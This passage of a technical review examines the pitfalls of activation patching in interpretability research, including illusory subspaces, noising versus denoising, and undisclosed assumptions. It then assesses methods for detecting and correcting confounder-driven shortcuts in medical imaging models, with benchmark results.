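Patching a whole layer changes everything the layer encodes, so researchers often patch a single direction that they hope corresponds to one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

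h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the input's effect to the output.

In a run with x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1). We patch in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This spreads the difference of 4 in the first unit evenly over both, which gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output matches that of the x = 5 run, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. The patch used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, which is connected to the output.

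Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right next word is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how far patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. In one block of neurons (an MLP layer), patching the learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, while patching the entire block raised it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

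A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed a similar check. Its effect fell from 140.7% to 127.5% after the removal. Other experiments also suggested that the model uses this direction, so patching a direction can be informative when researchers check how the patch works.

The line between real and illusory directions is not entirely sharp. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units of the three-unit network puts the "illusory" direction in place of the faithful one. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to real models, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Wu and colleagues dispute their interpretation.

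Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?* that doesn't depend on calling a direction dormant. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network, patching everything raises the output by 4. The illusory direction contributes 4, the third unit contributes 4, and the remaining direction contributes −4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

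Some methods train a direction to have as large an effect as possible on the model's output, so they tend to find directions with a larger effect than changing the input has. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction learned in this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A large effect from a learned direction is weak evidence that the direction encodes the concept. Researchers can guard against this error by also patching the whole activation, which involves no training.

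### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Patching a whole component avoids the problem of choosing a direction, but its effect may depend on what the other components are doing. There are two ways to patch. *Noising* runs the model on the original ("clean") prompt and gives one component its activation from an altered prompt. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one component's clean activation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measure different things:

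noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Only the denoising effect belongs to the component's own path. The interaction measures how far its contribution depends on everything that bypasses it.

Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right name, and the output is 1 if at least one of them does. With the clean prompt, corrupting one head changes nothing because the other still supplies the name, so the noising effect is 0. With the altered prompt, restoring one head raises the output from 0 to 1, so the denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If the output needed both heads, the noising effect would be 1, the denoising effect would be 0, and the interaction would be +1.

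In GPT-2, noising gives misleadingly low scores to some backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the right name. Denoising overlooks heads that detect repeated words, because these matter only when other heads are active. Reporting only one of the two scores will therefore miss some of these heads. A search that disables heads one at a time, like the one for the heads behind arbitration failure in medical models, could miss backup heads for the same reason noising does.

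The interaction is small when the two prompts are very similar, and zero when the later layers just add the two influences. On a task in which a single word changes between singular and plural, the two scores ranked heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the task with Mary and John, for one way of altering the prompt, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years. Small artificial networks with known mechanisms, which researchers use to test patching methods, rarely show the problem. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was practically zero throughout.

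Effects also don't add up across components. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the 26 heads of the published circuit for the name task lowered the preference for the right name by about 4.7, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which can't be predicted from scores for single heads.

### States that single edits never reach

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask which explanations an experiment could distinguish, before looking at its outputs. Suppose one head feeds another, and the numbers a and b summarise their respective outputs. Patching the first head also changes the second, say along the line b = ma + c. Patching the second leaves the first at its normal value, so the states lie on the line a = a₀. Patching one head at a time therefore reaches only these two lines in the plane of possible states.

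Any explanation of how the output depends on a and b can then have a rival that adds a multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The interaction term is zero when only one head is patched, so the two explanations give the same result for every experiment that patches one head at a time, but different results when both heads change independently. If the candidate explanations are cubic polynomials in a and b, they form a ten-dimensional space, and single patches can't detect three of those dimensions, or 30%. With five heads, the undetectable share is 71.4%.

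These figures assume idealised linear connections. When the connection runs through a softmax, the function that attention heads use to distribute their attention, single patches miss no polynomial term in the idealised case. In 185 runs on three trained language models, single patching could in principle detect every cubic difference, but often only faintly. In 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both heads at once as when they patched one.

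To test directly whether a head's measured effect carries over, researchers can change the upstream head and measure the downstream head's effect again. Kadu and colleagues did this for one connection in the published circuit for the name task, holding the downstream head's output fixed. The effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts met the size criteria they had set in advance. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured on the same task, because those were between each head and everything that bypasses it, not between one pair of heads.

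### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Patching supports a claim about a mechanism only if the chosen components account for all the causal paths, the patch does not activate a dormant path, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest (Lin and Liu, 2026, *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*). Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such identification assumptions. Five used a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, in place of an argument for identification, and three did so in part. The other two, which kept validation and identification separate, were both critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

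The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, so it can't show how common the practice is. The lack of dedicated sections is also partly a matter of format, since six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions to some extent. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who again found no dedicated sections. But these coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. They agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it also makes the counts less reliable.

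A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests the same. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence justified. That estimate depends heavily on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which may be just a convention in the field.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. An auditor who claims that a direction encodes the hospital could run one such test by patching the whole activation and checking that the direction's effect is no larger than the effect of that patch.

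Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal, whether or not anyone has identified the true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if explanations that would fail at the real goal would also fail at that task. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which work on data like their training data but fail when the distribution shifts.

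## Does finding a confounder help a model on new data?

Many developers look for confounding because they fear that a model will fail on new patients, so they need to know whether correcting for it prevents the failure and how much it lowers accuracy on data like the training data. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where hospitals often record possible confounders such as the scanner or the patient's age and sex. Researchers in this field usually report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

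### Models that recognised the hospital

In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed the disease, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.93 on other images from these two hospitals but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Knowing the hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images from the first two. A network trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time.

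Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to vary the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the association between hospital and pneumonia caused the failure, because the resampling was designed to change only that association.

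Badgeley and colleagues described a more extreme case in 2019. Their network, trained on 17,587 X-rays, detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a test set in which fracture risk did not vary with patients' traits, such as age. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when the researchers also balanced the risk across hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The network seems to have learned very little about the fractures themselves.

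### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. The graph is disease → drain → image, so the drain is a mediator and there is no confounder. The drain is still a shortcut, because a model that detects collapsed lungs is most useful before treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's AUC on NIH images was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without.

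Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students marked which images showed drains. Each test set had 300 images of collapsed lungs and 300 others. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs had drains and 0.77 when none did. The same networks had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66 on NIH images.

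These gaps may overstate or understate how much the networks rely on drains. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see, or their lungs may already have partly re-expanded. Erasing the drains from the same images would settle this, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues planned to look into how to do it.

### Benchmarks that reverse the association

The early cases show that shortcuts do harm, but only Zech and colleagues tested a remedy, resampling. Müller, Fay and colleagues compared several remedies in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024). They selected CheXpert images so that a patient's sex predicted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one.

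Two of the methods divide the network's representation into a part for the disease and a part for sex, and penalise dependence between them. One measures the dependence by distance correlation. The other, MINE, trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information, which is zero only if the parts are independent. Adversarial training instead uses a single representation and penalises it whenever a classifier can predict sex from it. Rebalancing changes only the training data, by repeating images of the rare combinations of disease and sex until all four are equally common.

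The table gives AUCs for detecting effusion on test images that kept the association with sex, removed it or reversed it.

| Method | Kept (95% match) | Removed (50%) | Reversed (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 |
| Rebalancing | – | 0.900 | 0.798 |
| MINE | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.830 | 0.534 |
| Adversarial training | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.674 |

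A model that recognised only the patient's sex would score about 0.95 where the association between sex and effusion held, 0.50 where it was gone and 0.05 where it was reversed. The uncorrected network had therefore also learned something about effusion, but not enough to make up for the reversal. MINE lowered the network's score by 0.047 where the association held, leaving it slightly below the sex-only model, but raised it by 0.119 where the association was gone and by 0.419 where it was reversed.

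Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, extended the comparison and combined each method with rebalancing. They used the effusion task again and added two others. In the first, networks had to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with line thickness as the shortcut. In the second, they had to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that weakened certain fine patterns. Each cell below gives the AUC without rebalancing, then with it, on test images with the association reversed.

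| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other correction | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.46 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.49 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

On X-rays, most of the improvement in AUC came from rebalancing. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs, but it made more difference to the representation. A simple classifier could predict sex from the disease part of the representation 85% of the time without any correction, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. This matters if a developer later fits a new last layer, which could use the remaining information about sex.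 MINE gave a similar result of 52%, but took 52 minutes to train instead of 3.

The poor results for maximum mean discrepancy are probably weak evidence against the measure itself. Müller and Berens's formula compares the distribution of the disease part with that of the confounder part, so two exact copies would incur no penalty even though they are completely dependent. This seems a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. With this penalty and rebalancing, the line thickness could be recovered from the digit part 98% of the time, compared with 84% for rebalancing alone.

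Most of the corrections also improved the AUC on the datasets' original test images. But none of the 2026 test sets kept the association from training, so the uncorrected networks could not benefit from it. The corrections might still lower the AUC on data that keeps the association.

### Adding diseases to X-rays

A developer can rebalance images only by recorded variables, and only if the data contain enough combinations of their values. Image editing can create the missing combinations. RoentMod (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) takes a real chest X-ray and a short prompt such as "right pleural effusion", and adds the finding while trying to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy. It combines an existing X-ray generator with a general image-editing model. The study examined a shortcut in which a model uses one disease as evidence for another. Severity of illness can act as a common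 cause, because very ill patients often have several findings at once.

Two readers judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89–99% of images, and the researchers dropped the other two. They then added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none, and recorded how four existing models' scores for the *other* findings changed. These scores shifted in all four models. Scores from ElixrB, a Google model, rose by 58–75 percentile points for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (oedema). Ark+'s scores changed least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20–58 points.

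Some of these reactions may have been correct. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images for most other prompts, and in 92% of those for oedema. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image is detecting something the edit added, so explaining its score by the requested finding would be confounded. Cooke and colleagues therefore also compare the models' scores with how often the readers saw each pair of findings together. The readers saw no unedited images for comparison, which may have made the edits seem more realistic than they were.

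To correct the shortcut, the researchers trained a network on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing network trained only on real NIH images. PadChest is a Spanish collection that neither network was trained on.

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
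| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The new network's predictions also changed much less when findings were added. But the largest gains at NIH were for oedema and hernia, which appear in only 268 and 191 of the NIH images that met the study's criteria. The edits supplied roughly 16,000 training images for each, made by a generator trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. These extra examples may explain much of the improvement, even if they didn't weaken any shortcut. Training another network on the same number of synthetic images with the usual combinations of findings would help separate the effect of extra examples from the effect of weakening a shortcut.

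The edits also created a new association. Each edit added only one finding, so the network learned to some extent that one finding makes others less likely, and it scored findings too low when several were present. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image. On PadChest, Ark+, which had trained on X-rays from several hospitals, still did better than the new network on every finding except hernia.

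### Penalising conditional dependence

A developer who has recorded the unwanted variables can instead use *DISCO*, which trains a model to minimise

prediction error + λ × dependence(Ŷ, B | Y)

where Ŷ is the prediction, B the unwanted variables, Y the label and λ the strength of the penalty. The method estimates the dependence around each training case in turn, giving the most weight to cases with similar labels. It then measures whether pairs with very different predictions also tend to have very different values of B. This works for continuous labels and for several unwanted variables at once. Earlier versions of the calculation needed memory that grew with the cube of the number of cases in a training batch, and the faster of the two new versions reduces this to the square.

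The table shows results on test data without the association. The scores are accuracies, except for the two marked R². For MNLI, the score is the accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset (unwanted variable) | No correction | Better DISCO version | Best other method | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sex from faces (skin tone) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
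| Pose of faces (lighting) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Simple shapes, R² (horizontal position) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Two blobs, R² (brightness of one blob) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| MNLI sentence pairs (negation words) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |

The penalty recovered much of the lost performance on every dataset, though never all of it where the comparison was possible. For all datasets except MNLI, the researchers chose between trained models using validation data without the association. A developer with only confounded data would have to choose λ some other way. The scores also don't measure how the penalty affects performance where the association still holds.

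By default, the method treats mediators like confounders, but a developer can exempt those that carry useful information. For collapsed lungs, it would make sense to penalise dependence on the drain and exempt the size of the collapse.

### When confounder and label almost coincide

All these corrections need counterexamples, such as men without an effusion and women with one. *DISCO* explicitly assumes that every value of the unwanted variable occurs with every label. If all the patients with an effusion were men and all the others were women, nothing in the data would distinguish a network that detects effusions from one that detects men. Müller and Berens cite a real dataset that comes close to this, a widely used COVID-19 collection in which nearly all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals.

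The evidence for separating a label's effect from a confounder's becomes weak well before the counterexamples run out. Suppose a developer regresses an image feature on both the label and the confounder, as in the regression correction for digit colours. Let s be the share of cases in which the label and confounder match, and suppose each takes its two values equally often. Their correlation is then ρ = 2s − 1, and the variance of the label's estimated effect is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

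| Share that match | Counterexamples in 10,000 cases | Variance of the label's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | × 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 | × 2.8 |
| 95% | 500 | × 5.3 |
| 98% | 200 | × 12.8 |
| 100% | 0 | no estimate possible |

Rebalancing doesn't add evidence. At 98%, it repeats the same 200 counterexamples about 49 times each, and the network may memorise them.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation*. The graphs they study are data made of nodes and links, such as molecules, rather than causal graphs. They built artificial graphs in which one part determines the label and another part is associated with the label only in training. As they raised this bias from 10% to 80%, three ordinary networks got much worse, while three methods designed to find causal structure generally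 held up better. At 90%, the causal methods' accuracy also dropped sharply.

Gao and colleagues don't explain the drop. A shortage of counterexamples is a likely cause, but probably not the only one, since the medical benchmark's best methods still worked when 98% of cases matched. Their training data recorded the confounder for every image. Methods for graph data generally have to infer which part of each graph to ignore, and a part that accompanies the label nine times out of ten looks almost as reliable as the true cause. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues deliberately treated some of the confounding part as causal, and accuracy fell as they increased the share.

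Some of the medical methods still performed poorly in the 98% setting. Adversarial training, for example, was competitive on the retinal scans at 95% but not at 98%. On the digit task, no correction helped much until more than 85% of the training cases matched, because the uncorrected network made little use of the shortcut below that level.

### Whether to remove the signal

Some researchers object that a confounded variable can carry real information. The hospital did predict pneumonia in Zech and colleagues' data. When Badgeley and colleagues gave a model the patient and hospital variables along with the image, its AUC for hip fractures rose from 0.78 to 0.91. At a hospital whose patients and procedures stay the same, removing such information only makes the predictions worse.

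Supporters of removal answer that associations change, and in the hospital example the change needn't be large. If the disease rates in the two populations are p and 1 − p, diagnoses based on f have an accuracy of 0.05 + 0.9p, while the lesion-only model stays at 0.80. The two are equal at p of about 0.83, so removing the marker improves accuracy once one rate falls from 90% to below 83% and the other rises from 10% to above 17%.

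The 2024 benchmark allows a similar estimate for handwritten digits. Without correction, accuracy was 98.2% when 95% of cases matched and 86.4% when half did. With MINE, accuracy was 93.5% and 91.6%. If accuracy changes linearly between these points, MINE is more accurate when fewer than about 74% of cases match. This figure is rough because the two tests used different images.

It is less clear how often associations change this much in hospitals, because the benchmarks create their reversals by selecting images. Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz (2022), in *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed work from 2018 to April 2022 and found that clinical research building on causal methods was still limited.

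Removing a confounder can also help when the new data have the same distribution as the training data, if a doctor combines the score with other knowledge. Suppose an image from population 1 has a marker but no lesion. The model f gives it 0.61, partly because the marker suggests population 1. A doctor who knows where the patient comes from, and that the odds of disease there are 9 to 1, may multiply the score's odds by 9 and get 0.93. This counts the population twice. The correct probability is 0.69, which the doctor would get by multiplying the odds of the lesion-only score (0.20, or 1 to 4) by 9.

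A causal graph can help a developer predict whether removing an unwanted variable will improve a model's performance at a new hospital. Removal should help if the variable is linked to the disease only through a common cause or selection, and that link will differ at the new hospital. The disease must also leave other signs in the image that look the same at both hospitals, which is the main condition behind the robustness results for invariant models. The hip-fracture network had apparently learned hardly any such signs, so removing the patient and hospital variables would have left it with almost nothing. If the disease itself produces the variable, the developer has to ask whether that effect will be the same at the new hospital. Lesions will usually form as before, but the presence of drains depends on how and when doctors treat their patients.

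The graph also shows that the correction should target the source of the traces, because erasing one trace leaves the others, as with the printed marker. Müller and Berens list side markers, annotations and image borders among the traces in the COVID-19 data.

A developer can still use the information that the hospital provides by combining the lesion-only score with each population's current disease rate, as the doctor did. In the example, this gives an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for f, and it stays at 0.90 if the two disease rates swap, as long as someone updates the rates.
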